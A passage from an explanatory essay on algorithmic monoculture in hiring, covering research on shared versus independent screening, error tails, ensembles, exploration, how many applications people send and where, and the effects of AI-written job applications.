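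Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its first choice, it can take the second name on its list or meet again the next day and make a new ranking of the remaining candidates. They prove that meeting again is better if, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. If a firm also does better hiring after a less accurate competitor than after a more accurate one, there is always some shared ranking that both firms will choose to use even though it leads to a worse result.

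Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but the harm can be small. In the three-candidate example, both firms choose the shared ranking when they would do better with separate ones only if the shared ranking gets the whole order right between about 40.4% and 41.8% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better with its own, and above it, both firms do better sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example in which sharing reduces the total value by about 4%, and another, with three firms and four candidates, in which each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551.

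Under some other kinds of error, a new evaluation doesn't help. In the Plackett-Luce model, where a ranking is a series of separate draws for first place, second place and so on, the next name on the old list is exactly as good as the first name on a new one. Kleinberg and Raghavan even found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

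### Getting a job on the highest score

Separate evaluations can have a much larger advantage when there are many firms. In Peng and Garg's model, an applicant under polyculture gets a job if the highest of their scores clears the firms' common cutoff.

An applicant's highest score is the one most likely to include a lucky error. But every applicant gets many chances at a lucky error, and if errors can't be very large, nearly everyone's luckiest error is about the same size. The best applicants therefore still have the highest scores.

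In Peng and Garg's market with 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 places, errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. If two applicants have true values of 0.7 and 0.5 and each gets one score, the weaker one scores higher 32% of the time. If each gets 25 scores and only the highest counts, the weaker one comes out ahead about 0.2% of the time. The applicants hired have an average true value of 0.67 with one shared score and 0.749 with 25 separate ones, and the best possible average is 0.75.

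Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the chance of getting a job approaches 1 for applicants good enough to deserve one of the places and 0 for everyone else. This can make polyculture better than a shared algorithm even if each firm's own evaluation is much less accurate. The theorem requires errors with light tails, meaning that very large errors are so rare that the largest of many is predictable. Errors that follow a bell curve meet this condition.

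The opposite happens when errors have long tails, as Peng and Garg (2024) show in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, which describes the same problem in terms of students and colleges. An error *X* is long-tailed if, for any fixed amount *d*,

Pr(*X* > *x* + *d* | *X* > *x*) → 1 as *x* → ∞.

In other words, an error that exceeds a very high level will almost certainly exceed a slightly higher one too. The next table compares two applicants whose true values differ by 1. It shows how many times as likely the stronger applicant is to clear a single firm's cutoff as the weaker one, depending on how far the cutoff is above the stronger applicant's true value.

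| Type of error | Cutoff 2 above | Cutoff 4 above | Cutoff 10 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 | 17 | 110 | about 40,000 |
| Exponential (exceeds *x* with probability e⁻ˣ) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Long-tailed (exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*) | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 |

More firms mean more chances for each applicant, so the firms have to raise their cutoffs. With bell-curve errors, a higher cutoff increases the stronger applicant's advantage. With long-tailed errors, it reduces that advantage, because almost everyone who clears a very high cutoff does so through an unusually large error, and weak applicants get those about as often as strong ones. As the number of firms grows without limit, applicants' chances of a place become equal under long-tailed errors. Exponential errors fall in between. When Peng and Garg simulated 2,000 students competing for 1,000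 places with exponential errors, adding colleges hardly changed anyone's chances.

Nobody has measured which kind of error is more common in hiring. Ordinary differences of opinion between recruiters probably have light tails. Software that occasionally gives a near-perfect score to a CV it has misread would behave more like the long-tailed case, since no cutoff would exclude those mistakes. The banks in the lending example had a similar problem because their tests gave only a pass or a fail, so they could not raise the cutoff.

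The theorem also assumes independent errors, and language models' errors are far from independent. In the CV test by Kim and colleagues, models that agreed more closely with human raters made errors that were even more alike. Peng and Garg's experiment, in which each model predicted income from just two facts about a person, gave mixed results on accuracy. In 47 of 50 comparisons in Texas, five firms using different models chose more accurately than they would have if they had all shared any one of those models. In California, this was true in only 19 of 50 comparisons, although the firms beat the average of the five shared models in 44.

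### Averaging the scores

If 25 firms have each scored an applicant, an employer should learn more from the combined scores than from any single one. Hedden and Raghavan therefore argue that a good monoculture could use an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of several others. The ensemble could copy polyculture's results exactly by simulating all the firms, and it might do better.

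They tested this with simulations of 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each evaluation added an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ensemble gave every firm the average of the scores the firms produced separately under polyculture. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs and candidates could choose between offers.

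The ensemble produced the best hires on average in both versions, whatever the number of firms. Polyculture was a close second, and the single shared score was further behind. A shared score contains one piece of evidence about each candidate. Under polyculture there are many pieces, but each firm uses only its own. With the ensemble, every decision uses all of them.

Averaging beats taking the highest score here because errors in opposite directions cancel out. With 25 firms, the error in an average score has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with about 0.25 for the highest score. But averaging does worse if errors are instead spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, where the standard deviation is about 0.06 for the average and 0.04 for the highest score.

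Averaging also works badly when most evaluators make the same mistake. Suppose nine firms' software garbles the bookkeeper's CV and scores him 0.1, while a tenth reads it correctly and scores him 0.9. His average is 0.18, and an employer using the ensemble would probably refuse him. Under polyculture, the tenth firm might hire him. But a weak bookkeeper who fooled one firm out of ten could have the same scores. An ensemble could tell the two apart only with information about why the tenth score differed.

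*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how models can share mistakes on a test with known answers. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the correct minority often lost the vote.

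For *n* equally accurate evaluators whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average is worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent evaluations. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model that were making forecasts, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone. On the same formula, the correlation of about 0.65 that Kim and colleagues found makes an average of 20 CV-screening models worth only about 1.5 independent ones. More models would bring that figure no higher than 1.54.

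A useful ensemble therefore needs evaluators that use different information, which makes it expensive. Hedden and Raghavan imagine one firm that gives applicants a personality test and another that looks at their social media. A central algorithm would need both for every applicant, and the second might add too little to be worth collecting. If the variety comes from hiring managers' personal judgement, every manager would have to assess every applicant, which would defeat the purpose of automating the decision.

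Rival firms also have commercial reasons not to take part in an ensemble. A firm that is unusually good at spotting talent would be giving away its advantage. Hedden and Raghavan think competition could partly make up for the lack of an ensemble, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom a widely used algorithm overlooks. Competition may also be better for applicants, because if every firm used the same ensemble, an applicant it rejected would have nowhere else to apply.

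### How much firms can lose by choosing their own tools

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms can end up worse off when each chooses the ranking that suits it best, but not how much worse off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) shows that the loss is limited. The "price of anarchy" is the total value of the people firms would hire under the best combination of tools, divided by the total in the worst case where each firm chooses for itself and none would gain by switching alone. In the paper's model, this ratio is never more than 2, however many firms and tools there are.

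To see why, compare the firms' actual hires with those they would make under the best combination of tools. Other firms would already have hired some people in the second group before the firm that wants them gets its turn. If those people account for at least half of the group's value, the firms are already hiring at least half of the best total. Otherwise, more than half of the value is in people who would still be available. Each firm could then switch to its tool from the best combination and, on average, hire someone at least as good. Since no firm gains by switching, the actual hires must be worth at least half of the best total.

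The ratio can come close to 2, as in a contrived example where two excellent candidates of almost equal value are in an enormous pool of worthless ones. One tool always ranks the best candidate first and everyone else at random. The other always places both excellent candidates somewhere near the top. If all the firms used the second tool, they would hire both, but each firm does slightly better with the first, so they choose it and lose almost half the value. Both tools are shared, so the loss comes from choosing the wrong one.

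The limit depends on a condition called stochastic consistency. For any two candidates, whatever the positions of the others, a tool must be at least as likely to put the two in the right order as in the wrong one. Most standard models of random error meet this condition, but a biased tool may not. If the right order can be as little as (1 − *δ*) times as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises to

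1 + 1/(1 − *δ*)².

The limit is 2.56 when *δ* is 0.2 and 5 when *δ* is 0.5. If there is no restriction on how tools can be wrong, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

The limit also assumes that no candidate has negative value. When Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for workers who cost more than they produce, they can construct cases in which the best possible total is positive but the total under sharing is negative. Even where the limit holds, it concerns only the total value of the people hired, so a qualified applicant could still be rejected everywhere as long as firms hired someone nearly as good instead.

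In the interviewing model by Baek and colleagues, firms that choose separately but know and allow for their rivals' plans make almost as many hires as a central planner would arrange, if there are many firms and each can interview only a small share of the applicants. The total can approach *N* times the number of hires that *N* firms would make if they all interviewed the top scorers.

### Trying people whom one system would never try

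We have so far treated the accuracy of each evaluation as fixed. But firms also learn from experience, and only about the people they hire. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

Suppose graduates of a new bookkeeping course do well in the job 70% of the time, and graduates of the traditional course 60% of the time. A firm hires two graduates from each course, and afterwards always hires from whichever course has the better record. There is a 7.6% chance that both new graduates fail and at least one traditional graduate succeeds. The firm then never hires from the better course again, because that course's record stays at zero. If three firms learn separately, the chance that all three make this mistake is about 0.04%.

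Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A player with several levers has to balance exploitation, pulling the lever that looks best so far, against exploration, trying others to learn more about them. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that people who only exploit can fail to find the best option, even if they all see the results of earlier choices.

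A single algorithm can be designed to explore. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested this using applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. One algorithm picked the applicants most likely to get and accept an offer if interviewed. The other ranked applicants by the top of the plausible range for that chance. It would prefer an applicant whose chance was probably between 10% and 40% to one whose chance was probably between 25% and 35%, even though the latter had the higher expected chance.

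| Who chooses the interviewees | Interviewees the company would hire | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm that only exploits | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm that also explores | 27% | 24.3% |

The algorithm that explored had a hiring rate 5 percentage points lower than the other algorithm's, but still much higher than the recruiters'. It also chose many more people to interview from groups about which the company had little data. These hiring rates are estimates. The company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms would have chosen, so Li and colleagues inferred from similar applicants how those people would have done. Their main measure of success was whether the company hired someone, which could reflect the company's own mistakes in judging applicants, although a small sample of job ratings and promotions showed the same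 pattern.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that employers would accept much exploration from a shared platform. An employer that wants the best available person today has little reason to interview a riskier one to help the platform serve its next customer better. So they compared systems in which everyone only exploits, choosing whichever option currently looks best. In their first model, people choose one after another between two options. Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, plus a few initial results that everyone shares.

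In simulations with 1,000 choices, having more groups lowered the chance of failing to identify the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that polyculture always has this advantage if the process runs long enough. If a single system settles permanently on the worse option with probability *w*, then *k* groups with the same initial results all do so with probability *wᵏ*. As long as some groups settle on each option, the combined results eventually show which is better.

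But somebody has to combine the groups' data. In this model, polyculture succeeds if an observer with every group's data could identify the better option, even if some groups keep choosing the worse one. Everyone in the model can also choose the same option, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. Even if all firms share a ranking, most of them have to move down it and try people who weren't their first choice.

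A second simulation took this into account. In each of 200 rounds, every firm hired the person it thought best among those still available from a pool of 100 candidates. Polyculture again did better than ordinary monoculture, both in the quality of the people hired and in how well an outside observer could identify the best candidates at the end. However, polyculture started with more information, because each firm had its own five observations of every candidate, while under monoculture all firms had the same five. When Hedden and Raghavan gave a shared system all of polyculture's initial information, firms hired much better people than under polyculture, and the outside observer could identify the best candidates about as well.

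Real platforms may also explore more than they do in these models. Hedden and Raghavan point out that LinkedIn and other large platforms already experiment with what they show people, and that employers with varied tastes will try different candidates anyway. Banihashem and colleagues found that a small share of optimists, who assume uncertain options are good, can produce enough information for everyone.

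In the hiring simulation, though, every firm learns how all the other firms' hires turned out. Real employers rarely publish their staff's performance reviews. A firm that gave up on the new bookkeeping course after two bad hires may never find out that its competitors are doing well with the course's graduates, and will hold those two hires against the next graduate who applies.

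## Who can afford many applications

If nine firms wrongly reject the bookkeeper, a tenth can correct their mistake only if he applies. By then he has spent nine evenings on forms and tests, and some people have far fewer to spare. If further applications do bring new chances, only people who can keep applying will get them.

### More applications, more scores

Peng and Garg extend their model to cover this. Each applicant can now apply to only *k* firms, and *k* varies between people for reasons unrelated to ability. Everyone applies to their *k* favourites. All firms still share one cutoff, so nobody would do better by applying elsewhere. Under monoculture, the condition for getting a job stays the same however many applications a person sends, because a second firm can only repeat the first one's answer. Under polyculture, an applicant with a true value of *v* now has *k* independent errors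 to draw on instead of one from every firm, and gets a job if

*v* + max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₖ) > *P*(poly).

The table applies both conditions to the earlier market of 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 places, assuming every number of applications from 1 to 25 is equally common. It shows the chance of getting a job for a strong applicant (true value 0.8) and an average one (0.5).

| | 1 application | 5 applications | 25 applications |
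|---|---|---|---|
| Shared score, strong applicant | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shared score, average applicant | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Independent scores, strong applicant | 41% | 93% | almost 100% |
| Independent scores, average applicant | 11% | 44% | 95% |

With independent scores, an average applicant who applies everywhere is more than twice as likely to find a job as a strong applicant who applies once. Everyone who can send only one application does worse than under a shared score, because other people's extra scores raise the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.89.

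The best argument for polyculture is weaker when some people send more applications than others. Choosing people by their highest score picks out the best applicants when everyone has the same number of scores, but otherwise it partly rewards persistence. Peng and Garg conclude that firms under polyculture have a reason to even out how many applications people send.

The number of applications is irrelevant under a shared score only because all the cutoffs are equal. Peng and Garg simulated markets in which some firms were more popular than others. Applicants chose either their *k* favourite firms or *k* firms at random, and the random choice roughly imitates the usual advice to mix ambitious and safe options. Differences in the number of applications still mattered less under monoculture.

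### Money, time and motivation

College admissions show why applying to many places might favour the better-off. Some US colleges charged application fees of up to $100 in 2022–23. In 2021–22, students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared application system, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

Hedden and Raghavan use this point against the claim that polyculture gives people more control over their prospects, since much of that control goes to people with time and money. But they also mention Bambauer and Zarsky's reply that unemployed people may have more time and motivation to apply.

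Applying for a job is usually free, so time is the main cost. Chade and Smith (2006), in *Simultaneous Search*, prove that when decisions are independent, each further application adds less than the one before. If every job is worth *V* to an applicant and every application succeeds with probability *p*, the *n*th application adds

*pV*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose a job is worth £1,000 to each of two people, and each application has a 10% chance of success. The first application is worth £100, and each later one is worth 10% less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones fail. A man who is out of work and values the time an application takes at £10 should send up to 22, which gives him a 90% chance of a job. A woman who has to pay a babysitter £50 for the same time should stop after seven, which gives her a 52% chance.

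In this case, the unemployed applicant does have the advantage. But if software wrongly cuts both people's chances to 2% per application, the first application is worth only £20. The woman should then send none, while the man should send 35 and would still have only about an even chance of success. Applicants whom most firms misjudge therefore gain the least from each application, even though they need to send the most.

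Master's students sent an average of 32 to 60 applications a month and bachelor's students about 15 to 38, according to figures from the employment platform Simplify cited in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026). More educated people may have more resources for applying, but they may also be finding it harder to get the jobs they want, so this limited evidence doesn't settle who is able to send many applications.

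### Where to send the second application

Applicants can also choose where to apply, and the best choice depends on how closely the firms' decisions agree. For example, three firms might score bookkeepers from 0 to 1, with all scores equally likely. Firms A and B accept anyone above 0.7, and Firm C accepts anyone above 0.5. A bookkeeper who doesn't know his score has a 30% chance at Firm A.

If the firms all use the same score, also applying to Firm B leaves his chance at 30%. Applying to Firm C instead raises it to 50%, because Firm C also accepts scores between 0.5 and 0.7. If each firm scores him independently, adding Firm B raises his chance to 51% and adding Firm C raises it to 65%. A second firm with the same cutoff as the first is therefore worth applying to only if it might score him differently.

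But Firm C may pay less, so he must weigh his chances against how much he wants each job. Chade and Smith solve this problem for cases where the decisions are independent. The applicant starts with the option with the highest expected value (its worth multiplied by the chance of getting it), then keeps adding whichever option raises the total most. In their model, nobody should apply to a place just because it is easy to get into. They acknowledge that this can change when decisions are correlated. If two colleges always make the same decision, a student who applies to the better one should send a second application to a third college that is easier to get into.

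*Hedging When Applying* (Ali and Shorrer, 2025) develops a theory for the correlated case and applies it to jobs as well as colleges. An applicant chooses where to apply before learning the one score that decides every application. In the paper's example, a "reach" is worth 1 and has a cutoff of 0.78, a "match" is worth 0.45 with a cutoff of 0.5, and a "safety" is worth 0.25 with a cutoff of 0.125. The table gives the expected value of applying to each pair, both with the shared score and with independent decisions.

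| Two applications | One shared score | Independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and match | 0.346 | 0.396 |
| Reach and safety | 0.384 | 0.391 |
| Match and safety | 0.319 | 0.334 |

Someone with only one application should choose the match, by a tiny margin. Someone with two should choose the reach and the safety if the decisions use a shared score. The backup matters only if the reach refuses, and a refusal means the score was below 0.78. The chance at the match then falls from 50% to 36%, but the chance at the safety falls only from 87.5% to 84%. If the decisions are independent, a refusal from the reach doesn't change the other chances, so the match remains the better backup.

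Real employers probably fall between these cases. Ali and Shorrer also let each option have its own score,

*sᵢ* = *ρs* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *εᵢ*,

where *s* is common to all of them, *εᵢ* is specific to option *i*, and *ρ* sets how much they share. If *ρ* is at all above zero and there are enough options at different levels, the best list of two or more always includes a reach and a safety. Job seekers rarely know which firms share a vendor, so this is useful advice. In the example, reach and safety is the best pair under a shared score and almost the best under independence.

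*Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching* (Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman, 2024) reports three experiments in which participants earned money for good application choices. When schools judged students by a common priority rather than independently, participants aimed too high and left out attractive safe options. Shared screening may therefore make the ability to send many applications less of an advantage, and knowing where to send them more of one.

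Applicants can also send fewer applications by waiting for each answer before applying again. If seven firms use the same score and differ only in their cutoffs, an applicant can start with the firm whose cutoff is in the middle, then try only stricter firms after an acceptance or more lenient ones after a refusal. Three applications sent this way can achieve as much as seven sent together. But this works only if offers stay open and employers reply. *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) reports research by the company Employment Hero in which 44% of workers said that an employer had stopped responding to them during a job search.

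Correlated decisions make it harder to choose where to apply, but they can still leave applicants better off overall. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Diversifying college applications* (2026), Ali said their next paper finds that colleges adjust their standards when decisions are more correlated, so more applicants get into colleges they prefer. Peng and Garg's result about first choices is consistent with this.

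### Improving, tailoring and copying

An applicant with a free week could learn a new skill, study how one firm's screen works and tailor an application to it, or send more copies of the same application. The next table compares these options for someone applying to five firms with a 10% chance at each. It assumes that the new skill raises the chance of passing any screen to 13%, that tailoring raises the chance at one screen to 50%, and that the week allows five more applications to similar firms. The figures are invented, but they show how the best use of the week can change.

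| How the applicant spends the week | Chance of passing somewhere: independent screens | Chance of passing somewhere: one shared screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 41% | 10% |
| Learning a skill | 50% | 13% |
| Tailoring to one screen | 67% | 50% |
| Sending five more applications | 65% | 10% |

Sending the same application to many firms helps only when their screens differ. Tailoring the application is the best choice either way, but it helps far more when firms share a screen, because the same changes work at every firm.

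Hedden and Raghavan consider a possible objection to monoculture, that it encourages "gaming", or raising a score without becoming a better candidate. They describe a model in which gaming raises one score a lot and leaves the others unchanged, while real improvement raises every score a little. People then have the strongest reason to game when there is only one measure. But polyculture doesn't remove that reason, since an applicant can pick one firm and concentrate on its algorithm.

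They suggest that averaging many algorithms' scores could discourage gaming, because a trick that fools only one of five algorithms would add only a fifth as much to the average. That works only if real improvement raises the average more than gaming does. If an applicant could spend a week either on a trick that raises one score by 0.4 or on real improvement that raises all five by 0.03, they would still choose the trick, because it would raise the average by 0.08 instead of 0.03.

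A new skill can also help in the interview, on the job and in next year's search, and the table leaves out these benefits. Tailoring isn't always gaming. A bookkeeper who explains that he has used an employer's unusual accounting system tells the employer something true and useful.

The opposite worry is that monoculture leaves people too little control. If one platform scores each person only once, someone who is refused can't practise and do better at the next firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would take account of new qualifications and other things people can change. That would help an applicant who needs another skill, but not someone whose pymetrics games were interrupted and who only needs to retake the test.

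They also describe how a shared standard can help some applicants and hurt others. Suppose half of US colleges accept only the SAT, and the other half accept only the ACT, a rival admissions test. Most students have time to prepare for only one test, so they can apply to only half of the colleges. A student with more energy, or more money for tutors, can prepare for both and apply to every college. If every college then accepts either test, everyone can take the one that suits them and apply anywhere. Most students gain choice, but those who could prepare for both tests lose the advantage of applying to additional colleges where fewer people are competing.

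Similarly, when one hiring vendor uses games and another uses video interviews, an applicant who can prepare for both has access to more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture changes whose efforts pay off but does not clearly give people more or less control over their lives. That seems right, though applicants with little spare time then have a reason to prefer common tests that they can take once and retake when they improve.

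### When software writes the applications

AI tools that write and send applications have made copying and tailoring them much easier. Burleigh reports that Dan Shapero, LinkedIn's chief executive, said in 2026 that job seekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic. Simplify, an application platform, recorded an average of 45 applications a month per user in May 2025, up from 22 in 2024, though its users may apply more than most job seekers.

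Making applications easier to send may not help people who couldn't send many before. If the number of jobs stays the same, people gain mainly by applying more than their competitors. For example, if 1,000 equally good applicants compete for 500 jobs, with luck deciding which applications succeed, and everyone sends 22 applications, each has a 50% chance of a job. One person who sends 45 while the rest still send 22 has a 76% chance. Once everyone sends 45, the chance is back to 50%, and someone who still sends 22 has only a 29% chance, so people have to send more just to keep the chance they had.

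Job seekers call sending masses of AI-assisted applications "doomjobbing", and the experts in *What is 'doomjobbing'?* (Dabu, 2026) doubt that it is a good way to find work. Employers have responded with more automation. Burleigh cites a report by the company Greenhouse in which 63% of US job seekers said an AI had interviewed them. LinkedIn sells an assistant that narrows large pools of applicants, although Shapero says it doesn't reject anyone automatically. If the volume of applications leads many employers to buy the same screening tools, it could remove the differences between firms that made extra applications worth sending.

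Applicants who write everything themselves can suffer too. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they mistook for AI. Someone who naturally writes like a chatbot could be mistaken for one at many firms.

The best evidence on what AI-written applications achieve comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that, before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more customised improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Customising took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to finish the job successfully. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for customised proposals fell sharply, and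 customisation no longer predicted success.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about workers' ability from written proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, and the simulation leaves out any other effects of AI, but it shows how good applicants could be hired less often even when applying is free.

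Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023 to write proposals with one click. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Access made proposals more tailored and seemed to raise the chance that an employer would contact the worker by about 5%, though this second result was not robust. The link between tailoring and hearing from employers weakened by 52%. Total hiring did not detectably change, so any gains for the tool's users probably meant losses for other workers.

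Most users sent the AI's text with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation more time editing a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted proposals. Workers may have edited more when a job suited them, but the result suggests that a few carefully edited applications can lead to as many offers as a large number of automatic ones.

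The site also charged for extra bids. Free members could send 6 bids a month, members who paid $4.99 could send 50, and those who paid $8.95 could send 100. The editing result implies that an average AI-assisted bid had about a 0.44% chance of an offer. If each bid's chance were the same and independent of the others, a free member who sent all 6 would have a 2.6% chance of at least one offer in a month, and a member who sent 100 would have a 36% chance. These data are from 2023, and an extra bid may have become less valuable since then as more workers automated theirs.

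As tailoring became less informative, employers paid more attention to workers' records. The link between a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past reviews, and hearing from an employer became 22% stronger. This favours established workers over newcomers, who lack a work history even if they can now send 100 polished proposals. The site also uses the reputation score to rank bids for every employer, so a newcomer who ranks near the bottom for one employer will probably rank near the bottom for others.
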